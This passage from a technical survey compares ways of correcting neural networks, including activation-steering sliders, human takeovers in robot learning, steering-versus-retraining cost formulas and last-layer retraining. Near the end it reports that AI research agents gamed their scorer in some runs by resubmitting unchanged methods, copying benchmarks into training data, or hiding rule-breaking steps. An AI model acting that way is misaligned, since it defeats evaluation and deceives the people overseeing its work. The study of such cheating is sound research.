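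It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the vectors, since a slider can work without them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, turn a phrase in the prompt, such as "formal", into a slider that changes the probability of each next word:

$$\log p_\lambda=\log p_{\text{without}}+\lambda\,(\log p_{\text{with}}-\log p_{\text{without}})$$

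If the phrase raises the probability of "Dear" from 10 to 20 per cent, then $\lambda=2$ doubles it again to 40 per cent, before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Twelve people used this tool and ordinary prompting to reproduce given texts. On average, they met 3.61 of four criteria with the tool and 3.31 with ordinary prompting, and they rated the tool higher for adjusting the output (5.92 against 4.00 out of 7). Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of slider directly.

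People who choose a slider setting after two or three replies may also regret it later, because they can't yet know its longer-term effects. In the four-week trial of the friendliness vector, 2,028 British adults talked to Llama on weekdays, each at one of the five strengths. They found a moderate setting more engaging than the maximum. At first, they rated the friendly versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4. The friendly versions also left people sadder when conversations ended, and they were no more helpful and did not improve people's wellbeing.

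### What it takes, and who can do it

Activation steering does not clearly need less data than fine-tuning. In AxBench, fine-tuning outperformed every vector using only the 72 replies that contained the concept. The full set of 144 examples cost less than a cent. Vectors trained with gradients can need far more data. For example, the friendliness vector's training set had 10,169 prompts.

Averaging saves time during set-up because it takes no gradient steps. When a DimSteer user typed in a quality the tool had missed, a single modest graphics chip produced a new slider in 19 seconds on average. That speed depends on keeping the layer and range of strengths fixed. In AxBench, finding the best strength for one concept took 70 trial replies and a judge to grade them.

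Adding a vector takes almost no extra computation per reply. A steered draft in DimSteer took 15 seconds on average, within the range of 6 to 19 seconds for first drafts of the shared texts, but every new slider position requires another draft. Zhang and colleagues' sliders need more computation, because the model has to compute the next word's probabilities with and without each phrase. A fine-tuned model needs no extra computation if its changes are merged into the weights, while a prompt adds text that the model must process every time.

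An operator can undo steering immediately by setting its strength to zero. This is an advantage over changing the model's own weights, but not over prompts or LoRA adapters, which are just as easy to remove. Steering's main weakness is that it also changes behavior it wasn't meant to change. In AxBench, fine-tuned models were better than models steered with any vector at balancing expression of the target concept with following the instruction and writing fluently.

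Steering also requires access to a model's internal states, which many commercial services do not give their customers. Bo and colleagues could use only open models, with at most 9 billion weights, and even Llama-3.1-70B is far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Zhang and colleagues' method needs less access, but it must still read and change the probability of every possible next word. Customers who can only type into a text box have to write a better prompt or persuade the provider to add a slider.

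## Correcting robots and vehicles by taking over

Engineers call a network that controls a robot or vehicle a policy. It receives camera images and readings such as joint positions, and outputs movements, often many times a second. Unlike a classifier's mistakes, a policy's mistakes change the images it receives next. If it turns a car's steering wheel too far, the next camera image shows a different piece of road. Engineers usually train a policy first by plain imitation, in which a person drives the car or moves the robot arm by remote control and the network learns to reproduce the person's actions.

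### Why an imitated policy drifts

A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain hardly any images from the edge of the road. When a small error takes the car there, a policy trained on those recordings has had little training on what the camera shows, and its next action is likely to be worse. Robot data have the same gap. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, examined a sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. Only 3.68 per cent of the recordings contained a recovery, in which the robot backs out of an error and returns to a familiar position.

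Suppose a policy goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step and never gets back on course. The probability that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1-0.99^t$, so the expected number of bad steps in a task of $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-0.99^{t}\big)$$

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, and every step after that is also bad. It would average about 0.5 bad steps in a task of ten steps and 37 in a task of 100. A policy with the same error rate that got back on course after every bad step would average only 0.1 in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one.

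Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case in general terms. Let $J$ be the total cost of a task in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy $\hat\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. Then

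$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, the extra cost can be as high as 100, which means that the policy could fail at every step.

The bound changes if $\epsilon$ measures disagreement in the situations that the policy itself gets into:

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With the same numbers, the extra cost is at most $u$. If the expert can undo any mistake within three steps, $u$ is about 3. But if a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping a glass, $u$ can be as large as 100, and the linear bound is then no better than the quadratic one. The two error rates also differ, since a policy that errs 1 per cent of the time in the middle of the lane may err far more often at the edge.

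### From labels to takeovers

To reach the linear bound, the policy needs training in the situations that its own mistakes produce. DAgger, the method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell propose, collects them in rounds:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let it act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each situation with the right action.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train again, and return to step 2.

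They prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies comes close to the linear bound. In that bound, $\epsilon$ is the lowest average error any single policy could reach across the situations from all rounds. The proof assumes unlimited recordings in each round and a simple, bowl-shaped loss, which deep networks generally don't have.

DAgger also asks people to do something unnatural. A driver has to turn the wheel as if steering while the policy keeps control, so the car does not respond as expected. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this makes the labels worse and can be unsafe. In their human-gated version, the person decides when to take over:

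1. The policy acts while the person watches.
2. The person seizes control when something is going wrong, and later hands it back.
3. The program stores what the sensors recorded and what the person did.
4. The program updates the policy, either straight away or after a batch of runs.

Taking over is the usual correction loop, except that the person finds the fault and gives the correction in a single action. Kelly and colleagues got better results this way than with DAgger or plain imitation, in both a simulated and a real driving task. However, the DAgger bound doesn't apply directly, because the person labels only the situations in which they have control.

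### What the policy learns from a takeover

HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy what the person did after taking over, but does not use what the policy did just before. Those earlier steps are informative because they led to a situation that the person thought needed correcting.

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, use that information to train self-driving cars. Their program estimates from the takeovers how good each action is, so nobody has to write a formula for good driving. It also penalises each takeover, which trains the policy to avoid needing one. If a driver keeps taking over when the car follows too closely, the policy can learn to keep its distance as well as how to brake. A second penalty discourages manoeuvres that disrupt the vehicles behind. Huang and colleagues report safer driving and faster learning than with traditional methods, but they tested the cars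 only in the simulators MetaDrive and CARLA. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, also found in simulation that a drone learned faster from demonstrations combined with takeovers than with ordinary supervised learning.

HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, adds reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to earn a reward. A small classifier looks at the camera images and gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. A second network, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the reward that will follow from action $a$ in situation $s$. Training moves this estimate towards

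$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a success 50 steps away is worth 0.61 and one 25 steps away is worth 0.78. The policy therefore has a reason to finish faster than the person who taught it, which copying alone can't provide.

HIL-SERL trains on takeovers without penalising them. It keeps one store for demonstrations and another for everything the robot does, puts each takeover in both, and draws half of every training batch from each store. This gives takeovers extra weight, but how far the policy keeps following them depends on the reward. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly using long takeovers to finish the task, because the $Q$ network may then overestimate the value of the situations before them, even though the policy could not have succeeded from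 there alone.

At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) developed a different method for $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a large model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. After each batch of runs, a value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If it predicts 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later predicts 30, the robot is 20 steps ahead of the forecast. The program labels an action "positive" if this lead exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, and trains the model on both kinds with the label as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, the program supplies the label "positive".

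Amin and colleagues label every human correction as positive, whatever the value network predicts. They point out that this is reasonable only if the corrections are always good. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method to humanoid robots for shops and keeps the same rule.

### Results on real robots

Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on assembly and handling tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard. It succeeded in every test run of every task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though fitting a timing belt took six hours of training. The baseline policies had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent. For ten of the 12 separately trained tasks, the baseline was HG-DAgger, trained with as many runs and about as many takeovers as HIL-SERL, and its average success rate on those ten was 54.2 per cent. HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared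 with 9.6 for the baselines.

Two of the tasks make it possible to separate the effect of the takeovers from the effect of reinforcement learning.

| Success rate | Memory card | Car dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% |
| Imitation with takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 29% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with takeovers (HIL-SERL) | 100% | 100% |

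The methods with takeovers started from only 20 to 30 demonstrations. Takeovers helped a little when the policy only copied them, and much more when it could also practise. They were not always necessary, since reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations and no takeovers also reached 100 per cent success at flipping an object in a pan.

Other laboratories may not get the same results from HIL-SERL. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) used it as the baseline on five tasks of its own. On the hardest, an assembly task, HIL-SERL succeeded 10 per cent of the time after 140 minutes, while the paper's own method, PACT, reached 62.5 per cent in 122 minutes. The researchers stood to gain from a weak baseline, but the gap between 10 and 100 per cent is too large to ignore.

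The tasks for $\pi^*_{0.6}$ were longer: folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The final version completed more than twice as many espresso and mixed-laundry tasks per hour as the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on every task except mixed laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

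It is hard to tell how much of this came from human corrections. For boxes, each of two rounds used 600 unassisted runs and 360 with takeovers. Boxes completed per hour fell at first, then rose to twice the original rate. But the model also improved at folding T-shirts and shorts over two rounds without any takeovers. In another test without takeovers, after 1,200 practice runs, it folded a shirt with the collar facing up 97 per cent of the time from a starting position in which it had often failed. Someone still had to judge whether each run had succeeded.

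### Takeovers against more demonstrations

The natural way to retrain here is to record more demonstrations. Hu and colleagues compared this with human corrections on a two-armed robot that had to put a shirt on a hanger and hang it up. When operators took over, they had to bring the robot back to a familiar position before continuing the task. They also had to end the run after the correction, because the robot would otherwise continue from a situation that it might never have reached alone.

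A policy trained this way can learn to retry. If each attempt at a step works half the time, three independent attempts all fail only one time in eight. Backing out is also often easier to learn than the step itself, since the robot can retreat to many good places but has only one right way to get a hanger into a collar.

With five hours of data, the policy hung the shirt in 78.3 per cent of 60 trials. An earlier project needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75 per cent, but it used a different robot and network. Hu and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their own laboratory, which showed a smaller advantage. They estimate that their method was at least twice as data-efficient as adding ordinary demonstrations. HG-DAgger also outperformed the demonstrations, but by less.

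Their budget counts recorded data, not all the time people spent. Runs that succeeded without a takeover were added to the training set without counting toward the budget, although an operator had to watch them. At a success rate of 78 per cent, an operator watches between four and five runs on average to see one failure. The saving in human time is therefore smaller than the saving in data.

HIL-SERL and the 200 demonstrations it was compared with may have required more similar amounts of human time than it seems. *Res-HIL* (2026) reports that recording 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes, depending on the task. At that rate, 200 would take one to two hours, while HIL-SERL trained for 1.5 hours on the memory card task and two hours on the dashboard task. This is only a rough check because the tasks and robots differ, but it suggests that takeovers would still clearly outperform demonstrations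 on those two tasks if human time were equal.

The main experiments with $\pi^*_{0.6}$ do not include a version trained on an equal amount of extra demonstrations. Amin and colleagues report the number of runs but not the hours of supervision. If each of the 360 box runs with takeovers had lasted the full ten minutes allowed, one round would have taken 60 hours of supervision.

### The person who has to watch

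Researchers often report the takeover rate, which *ReF-HIL* (2026) defines as the average share of steps in a run that the person controls. In HIL-SERL, the rate fell to zero as training went on, and the takeovers became shorter. With HG-DAgger, it did not fall consistently. Even when the rate is low, the person has to keep watching. At a rate of 5 per cent, they steer for three minutes of each hour of training and watch for the other 57.

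The timing of a takeover also matters. If the operator waits until a part has jammed, HG-DAgger can teach the policy to free the part but not to avoid the jam, because it discards the policy's own steps. An operator who takes over too early never finds out whether the robot would have recovered by itself. For fast movements, such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, Luo and colleagues considered takeovers impractical and used demonstrations instead.

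People's corrections also vary in quality. Amin and colleagues found that interrupting a running robot is disruptive and that even experts correct it inconsistently. Their method uses corrections mainly for large mistakes and lets the robot improve finer qualities, such as speed, through practice. Clear rules can reduce some of the inconsistency. In a simulated assembly task, operators without a rule about recovery spent three to ten times as long pushing the task forward as backing out of trouble. With the rule, the ratio was between one and two.

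Huang and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that long supervision can exhaust people, and they penalise takeovers partly to reduce this burden. But a tired supervisor may miss mistakes, and then the takeover rate falls even though the policy has not improved. Testing the finished policy without human help, as *ReF-HIL* does, can show whether it has improved.

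## What steering costs compared with retraining

A log of takeovers leaves out the time an operator spends watching the robot. Similarly, researchers studying other steering methods tend to record the time people spend drawing masks or moving sliders, but not the time they spend looking for faults beforehand or testing afterwards.

### A formula for the whole loop

A full account has seven items:

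- Set-up covers building or installing the tool and teaching people to use it. Some methods also need concept labels or demonstrations first.
- Search is the time it takes to find each fault.
- Expression is the time it takes to draw the mask, move the slider or write the correction.
- Computing covers training runs and any extra work per prediction.
- Waiting is the delay before the person sees the result.
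- Checking is the hunt for collateral changes.
- Upkeep is whatever keeps a correction working for as long as people use the network.

Some of these costs arise once, others with every correction. If a person needs time $a$ to inspect one output, and a share $p$ of the outputs contain a fault, that person inspects $1/p$ outputs on average to find one. With $d$ for the time to express a correction, $g$ for its computing and $k$ for its checking, $n$ corrections cost

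$$C_S(n)=F_S+n\,c_S,\qquad c_S=\frac{a}{p}+d+g+k$$

where $F_S$ is the sum of the one-off costs. Everything has to be in the same unit, such as working hours, with computing converted at its price.

Retraining has costs of the same form, $C_R(n)=F_R+n\,c_R$. Its fixed part is usually larger, because it includes a full training run and a new round of testing. Its cost per fault can be smaller, because one run can take in examples of many faults at once. Setting the two totals equal gives the break-even point:

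$$n^*=\frac{F_R-F_S}{c_S-c_R}$$

Retraining takes less time than steering beyond $n^*$ corrections. As a hypothetical example, suppose steering takes a fixed 5 hours plus 15 minutes per correction, while retraining takes a fixed 45 hours plus 3 minutes per fault. Retraining then takes 40 more hours up front but saves 12 minutes per fault, so the two break even at 200 corrections. If the engineer spends another 10 minutes checking each correction for collateral changes, the break-even point falls to about 109.

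The formula assumes that steering costs less than retraining to set up but more for each fault corrected. A concept bottleneck can cost more to set up, because someone has to label the concepts before anyone can correct one. If its corrections also cost more per fault, retraining is cheaper from the start. If steering costs less both to set up and per fault, it stays cheaper however many faults need correcting.

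A linear estimate also understates how much time steering takes in the long run. As people remove the common faults, the share of faulty outputs, $p$, falls and each fault takes longer to find. At 10 seconds per inspection, finding a fault takes 25 seconds on average if 40 per cent of outputs are faulty, but nearly 17 minutes if 1 per cent are. Sporring cites a large annotation study in which people needed about four seconds just to decide that an outline was fine. Each round of corrections took a little longer than the last, which fits the idea that smaller errors are harder to find.

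Corrections can also interfere with each other, as they did when a language model's success rate collapsed after a thousand weight edits. An engineer who retests every earlier edit after each new one runs $n(n-1)/2$ tests, or 19,900 for 200 edits. A program can run that many tests if each has a clear right answer, but 19,900 attention maps are too many for people to inspect.

The costs of waiting and upkeep are harder to estimate. An engineer can do other work during a training run, so a day's delay may cost very little unless the faulty network stays in use meanwhile. The cost of upkeep depends on the form of the correction. A team that replaces its network can train the new one on old masks, labels and recorded takeovers. Weight edits and steering vectors generally work only with the weights they were made for, so the team has to make them again.

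### GRADIA's masks, priced in labels

Gao and colleagues do not report how long their annotator spent on the gender classifier, so any figure is an estimate. When they planned the later judging of attention maps, they allowed 10 seconds for each. Assume that the annotator also took 10 seconds for each of the 750 photographs, and 30 seconds to draw each of the 295 masks:

$$750\times10+295\times30=16{,}350\ \text{seconds}\approx4.5\ \text{hours}$$

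If we also assume that labelling a photograph as a man or a woman takes 5 seconds, the same person could have labelled 3,270 new photographs in the same time, nearly as many as the 3,500 in the classifier's training set.

The 30-second figure could easily be wrong. The students who outlined boats and airplanes by hand for He and colleagues took less than 9 seconds per image. At 9 seconds a mask, GRADIA's corrections take 2.8 hours, enough time to produce about 2,030 labels. Someone also has to find new photographs to label, and the researchers had picked theirs by hand from a larger collection. If finding a suitable photograph takes as long as labelling it, the original 4.5 hours yield only 1,635 labels.

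More labels might not have been a better use of the time. The masks did not reliably improve accuracy, so even a small gain from extra labels would have been better on that measure. But more photographs of the same sort would probably have kept the link between men and bicycles, while the masks did shift the network's attention. It would be more sensible to spend the 4.5 hours looking for photographs of women with bicycles and men without them, but the study did not test this.

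The 119 masks for mislabelled photographs brought most of the improvement in attention. By the same estimate, they take about an hour, because nobody has to judge the attention first, and the full procedure takes another three and a half hours.

Accounting for annotation time also changes the comparison in the experiment with very few photographs. Labelling and masking a photograph takes 35 seconds, as long as labelling seven photographs without masks. Gao and colleagues compared one masked photograph of each gender with one plain photograph of each, but they should have used seven plain photographs of each to make the annotation time equal.

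Checking the result took longer than the researchers expected. Each assessor had to judge 3,000 attention maps, which comes to more than eight hours at 10 seconds each. With rests, the fastest assessor took three days and the slowest a week. An engineer who wants to compare one network before and after correction on 750 test photographs has to judge 1,500 maps. That takes over four hours, nearly as long as making the corrections.

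### DeepFuse's measured times

The DeepFuse trial replaced some of these guesses with measurements. Its engineers spent 25 minutes on average correcting attention, then about 20 minutes the next day reviewing the result. Individual totals ran from 17 to 68 minutes. The engineers first had half an hour of introduction and practice, which counts as set-up time. The hours of fine-tuning between the two sessions needed a system administrator.

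At DeepFuse's pace of three seconds per photograph, correcting GRADIA's 750 photographs would take about 38 minutes, the time needed for 450 labels instead of 3,270. That is a sevenfold difference, although in both systems people correct the attention of a gender classifier. Most of the difference comes from DeepFuse's object detector. The same detector could also search a photograph collection for women with bicycles, so retraining would take less of people's time too.

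The engineers spent four-fifths as long on review as on drawing corrections, even with an automatic count of reasonable maps. Timing only the drawing would have left out nearly half of their work.

### Giving both sides the same afternoon

Both studies compared labels with labels plus masks, which shows whether the masks help. It doesn't show whether an engineer with limited time should spend it on masks or on data. That question requires a matched-budget test, in which researchers give steering and retraining the same human time and computing, then compare the results on inputs that nobody corrected.

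The compute total has to include failed attempts. If the researchers train with five values of $\lambda$ for the attention loss, the retraining baseline should get five training runs as well. The baseline should also be allowed to use the examples a competent engineer would collect, rather than a random sample.

*ER-Test* (2022) has a workable design for text, where the counterpart of a mask is a rationale, the words a person marks as the reason for a label. To estimate how long each of three kinds of annotation takes, the researchers had 178 crowd workers annotate the same 200 film-review sentences. They used those times to work out how many examples of each kind could be annotated in a given number of hours and added to the 1,000 that every condition starts with. If a rationale takes three times as long as a label, an hour yields a third as many. The design's weak point is that the times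 come from small samples, so estimates for many hours of work don't account for fatigue.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) puts the price of an image label at 1.2 cents and a box around an object at 3.6 cents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks. Its training method uses a highlighted region in each image as an explanation, which should cost about as much as a box. The method needed at most a third as many images as training on labels alone, and sometimes only a tenth when the training set was very small. The paper argues that explanations are therefore better value than labels alone for someone who starts with unlabelled images.

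Cutting the number of images threefold doesn't save money if each one needs both a label and a region. If the region costs 3.6 cents on top of the label, each image costs 4.8 cents, four times the price of a label alone. A hundred such images cost $4.80, compared with $3.60 for 300 labels, so the method saves money only if it cuts the number of images more than fourfold. If the 3.6 cents already include the label, a threefold cut breaks even. At a tenfold cut, explanations are cheaper in either case, so they suit a team with very little data.

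Rationales for long documents take much longer. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give reasons, reports how long people took to mark all the evidence in a document. The average was 5 minutes for a film review, 21 for a passage used to answer a yes/no question, and 31 for a medical text, which cost $13 each because the annotators were medical professionals. The researchers had not expected the yes/no passages to take 21 minutes and had set a fixed fee of $1.50, so they unintentionally paid about $4.30 an hour. These figures overstate the extra time and money a rationale takes, because they include reading the document, which is also necessary for labelling alone. Even so, the price of drawing a box on a photograph is a poor guide to the cost of rationales for long documents.

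### Effort claims in segmentation

Much of the available timing data concerns segmentation, the outlining of objects in images. Sporring reports one live comparison, which tested RootPainter, a program that trains on a person's corrections while they work. Two of its developers annotated three sets of plant images, once by correcting the network's mistakes and once by outlining everything for the same length of time. On new images, measurements from the two networks agreed with the reference measurements to a similar degree ($R^2$ of 0.80 for corrections and 0.75 for full outlines, where 1 is perfect). The standard errors were 0.04 and 0.07, and the difference was not significant. The corrections always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

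This test had two annotators, both of them authors, so it could have missed a useful advantage for either method. The other savings that Sporring reviews look larger, but they come from less rigorous comparisons.

| System | Reported saving | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RootPainter3D, hearts on CT scans | 122 seconds per heart instead of 421 | The slower cases at the start |
| XpertLoop, organs on CT and MRI scans | Up to 90% of the time for kidneys, 48% for tumours | The work of training the network |
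| Cellpose 2.0, cells | 167 hand-drawn outlines instead of 663 | The length of the sessions |
| CEREALS, street scenes | 17% of the clicks for full annotation, instead of 34% | Real people, since a program supplied the labels |

The first two results hold for the next scan once a good network exists, but they do not establish a saving over the whole project. RootPainter3D's times come from one physician's last ten hearts out of 933, and at the beginning that physician was slower with the program than without it. XpertLoop's estimated saving on tumours was $5.63 per examination, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of $7.26 to a gain of $26.09. That estimate excludes infrastructure and development costs.

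The Cellpose and CEREALS figures are counts of outlines and clicks, which don't convert directly into hours. Cellpose's drop from 663 outlines to 167 came partly from the correction loop and partly from starting with a pretrained network, without which the annotator needed 370.

Steering can also save less time than a ready-made outlining model. In a study of surgical videos, annotating each video took 6.34 minutes by hand, 3.56 with a network that learned from earlier corrections, and 1.60 with SAM2, a ready-made outlining model. Tools that are equally fast can also lead to networks that perform differently. Five people who outlined organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues, took 0.7 seconds per object with either of two tools, but the networks trained on the results scored 0.51 and 0.42 on test images.

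### A claim of three to four times less effort

Shaeri, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals*, claim that their tool reduces annotation effort three- to fourfold compared with standard retraining. The tool shows how a network has divided a street view into sky, trees, buildings and so on, and highlights regions that are likely to be wrong. The user clicks to select a whole region of similar colour or texture and gives it the right label. The program then applies the same correction to similar regions in other images.

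Twelve people each corrected 20 images. A correction took 24 seconds with the tool, 54 with refinement by clicks, and 95 with annotation of every pixel. The claimed speedup of up to four times therefore holds only against annotating every pixel, and the speedup over clicks is 2.25 times. Sporring points out that the paper gives no margin of error for these times.

More importantly, all three figures are times for annotating an image, and none measures what retraining takes. To support the claim, the researchers would have to retrain a network on as many conventionally annotated images as fit into the same time. Fifty corrections take 20 minutes, enough time to refine 22 images by clicks or annotate about 13 in full. Shaeri and colleagues write that they ran significance tests against the strongest baseline at an identical annotation budget, but their published accuracy tables contain only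 uncorrected networks and variants of their own method. The corrected networks did better, by 8 to 9 points of overlap on the street views, but the tables do not show what 20 minutes of ordinary annotation would have achieved.

Copying corrections to similar regions could save more time than the quick editing. After 50 corrected images, the program made 62 per cent of the edits itself. But it finds similar regions partly by colour, and many of the network's faults come from relying on colour. A correction that relabels a blue patch from sky to building could spread to patches of real sky. Shaeri and colleagues guard against this by requiring a close match on two kinds of features and flagging doubtful cases for a person to check. That checking also takes time, which the 24 seconds may not include.

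### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining only part of a network can take much less computation than a new training run. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept a trained network's features and refitted only its final layer, using a small set of images in which the shortcut the network had learned no longer predicted the answer. One test used photographs of land birds and water birds, most of them on a matching background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 75 to 93 per cent. In another test, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 47 to 88 per cent. On large ImageNet networks, the new layer took only minutes to train on a single GPU.

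This works because a network that relies on the background has often learned to recognise the bird as well, but its last layer gives the background too much weight. A person notes the background of each image, which takes an hour and 40 minutes for the roughly 1,200 bird photographs in the validation set, at an assumed 5 seconds each. No drawing is required, but someone has to know what the shortcut is and have some images where it fails.

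Later work relaxed part of that requirement. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) chose the images by looking for mistakes and for disagreements between models. They nearly matched the original method with less than 3 per cent of the class labels in the held-out data, although they still used notes about the shortcut to choose their settings. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical images and found that it could improve results for the worst group while the network remained susceptible to the shortcut. A new last layer also can't use a feature that the rest of the network never learned.

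Neither the GRADIA study nor the DeepFuse trial included this baseline, which would have been harder to beat than ordinary fine-tuning and would have needed few extra resources.

For language models, too, the conventional remedy seldom means training again from scratch. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported the computing used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions from human feedback. They measured it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work for a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations a second. Training the original GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning the largest version of InstructGPT on people's example answers took 4.9, and the later stage, which used their preferences between answers, took 60. Together that is less than 2 per cent of the original training. The share may be quite different for current models, but even in 2022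 the relevant comparison for a steering method was with fine-tuning rather than training from scratch.

### When models do the work

People's time makes up the largest part of most of these totals, so the obvious way to reduce them is to have a model do some of the work. DeepFuse's detector already assesses attention maps, and the language models that Ropinski and Kranz tested made a weight edit in about three minutes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further and automated the search for a retraining method in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

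For each of ten language model faults, such as deception, flattery and inventing facts, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score from a separate program. It then started again with its next idea.

The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculates the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

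$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap. The program then takes the geometric mean of the three results, so a method that closes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of the gaps scores 0.27, and one that leaves any one benchmark unimproved scores 0. The program also rejects methods that clearly damage the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, so it automatically catches some collateral changes.

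For all ten faults, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and spent up to eight hours on a proposal. People made proposals for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Five agents cost about $128 in that time, at $4 an hour each. One proposal from a person paid $150 an hour could cost up to $1,200.

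These prices understate what the agents cost because they leave out the graphics chips. About 150 half-hour training runs per fault take 75 hours of chip time before any testing. The people could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest.

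People still have to specify what the model should do. They have to build or choose benchmarks and make sure that these measure the fault. They need several, because methods tuned on only one did not generalise. They also have to watch for cheating, which the researchers found in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the benchmark in their training data or concealed a step that broke the rules.

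*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on making models safe could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. This is because much of the work consists of vague tasks on which people can't easily tell good results from bad. Chen and colleagues chose faults with established benchmarks partly to avoid this problem. A complaint such as "the network looks at the wrong part of the picture" may have no benchmark until a person has marked a few hundred pictures.

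Automation lowers the fixed cost of retraining. If that cost fell from 45 hours to 25 in the invented example, the break-even point would drop from 200 corrections to 100. Automation can also reduce the human work in steering, so which method takes less work will depend on which one's human work is easier to automate. Finding a training method for a measurable fault seems fairly easy to automate, but deciding whether an unfamiliar behaviour is a fault at all is much harder.

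### The methods side by side

The times below come from the studies already described, apart from the 5 seconds assumed for a label.

| Method | Human input | Computing | Delay | How long it lasts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks on attention maps | About 3 to 10 seconds per image, more to draw by hand | A fine-tuning run | Hours | In the weights | The map improves and the decision does not |
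| Concept intervention | A changed value per case | Almost none | None | One output, unless a memory stores it | A partial correction makes the answer worse |
| Removing a concept | About half a minute per classifier | Almost none | Seconds | Every later input | Useful evidence goes too |
| Stored examples | A verdict per mistake | Almost none | Almost none | Until someone deletes the entry | The correction applies too widely or too narrowly |
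| Weight edit | One fact or a few images | Small | Minutes | Until someone replaces the weights | Collateral changes, which build up over many edits |
| Activation steering | Example texts, then a slider | Small per reply | Seconds per draft | While it stays switched on | The model follows instructions less well |
| Takeovers | Constant supervision, often 1 to 2.5 hours per task | Training alongside | Hours | In the weights | A tired supervisor misses mistakes |
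| Last-layer retraining | A note about the shortcut for each image | Minutes on one chip | Minutes | In the last layer | The network never learned the right feature |
| Fine-tuning on new data | About 5 seconds per label, plus finding the data | A fine-tuning run | Hours or days | In the weights | The new data repeat the old correlation |
| Automated retraining | Building and checking benchmarks | Dozens of chip-hours | Up to two days | In the weights | The scores improve and the fault remains |
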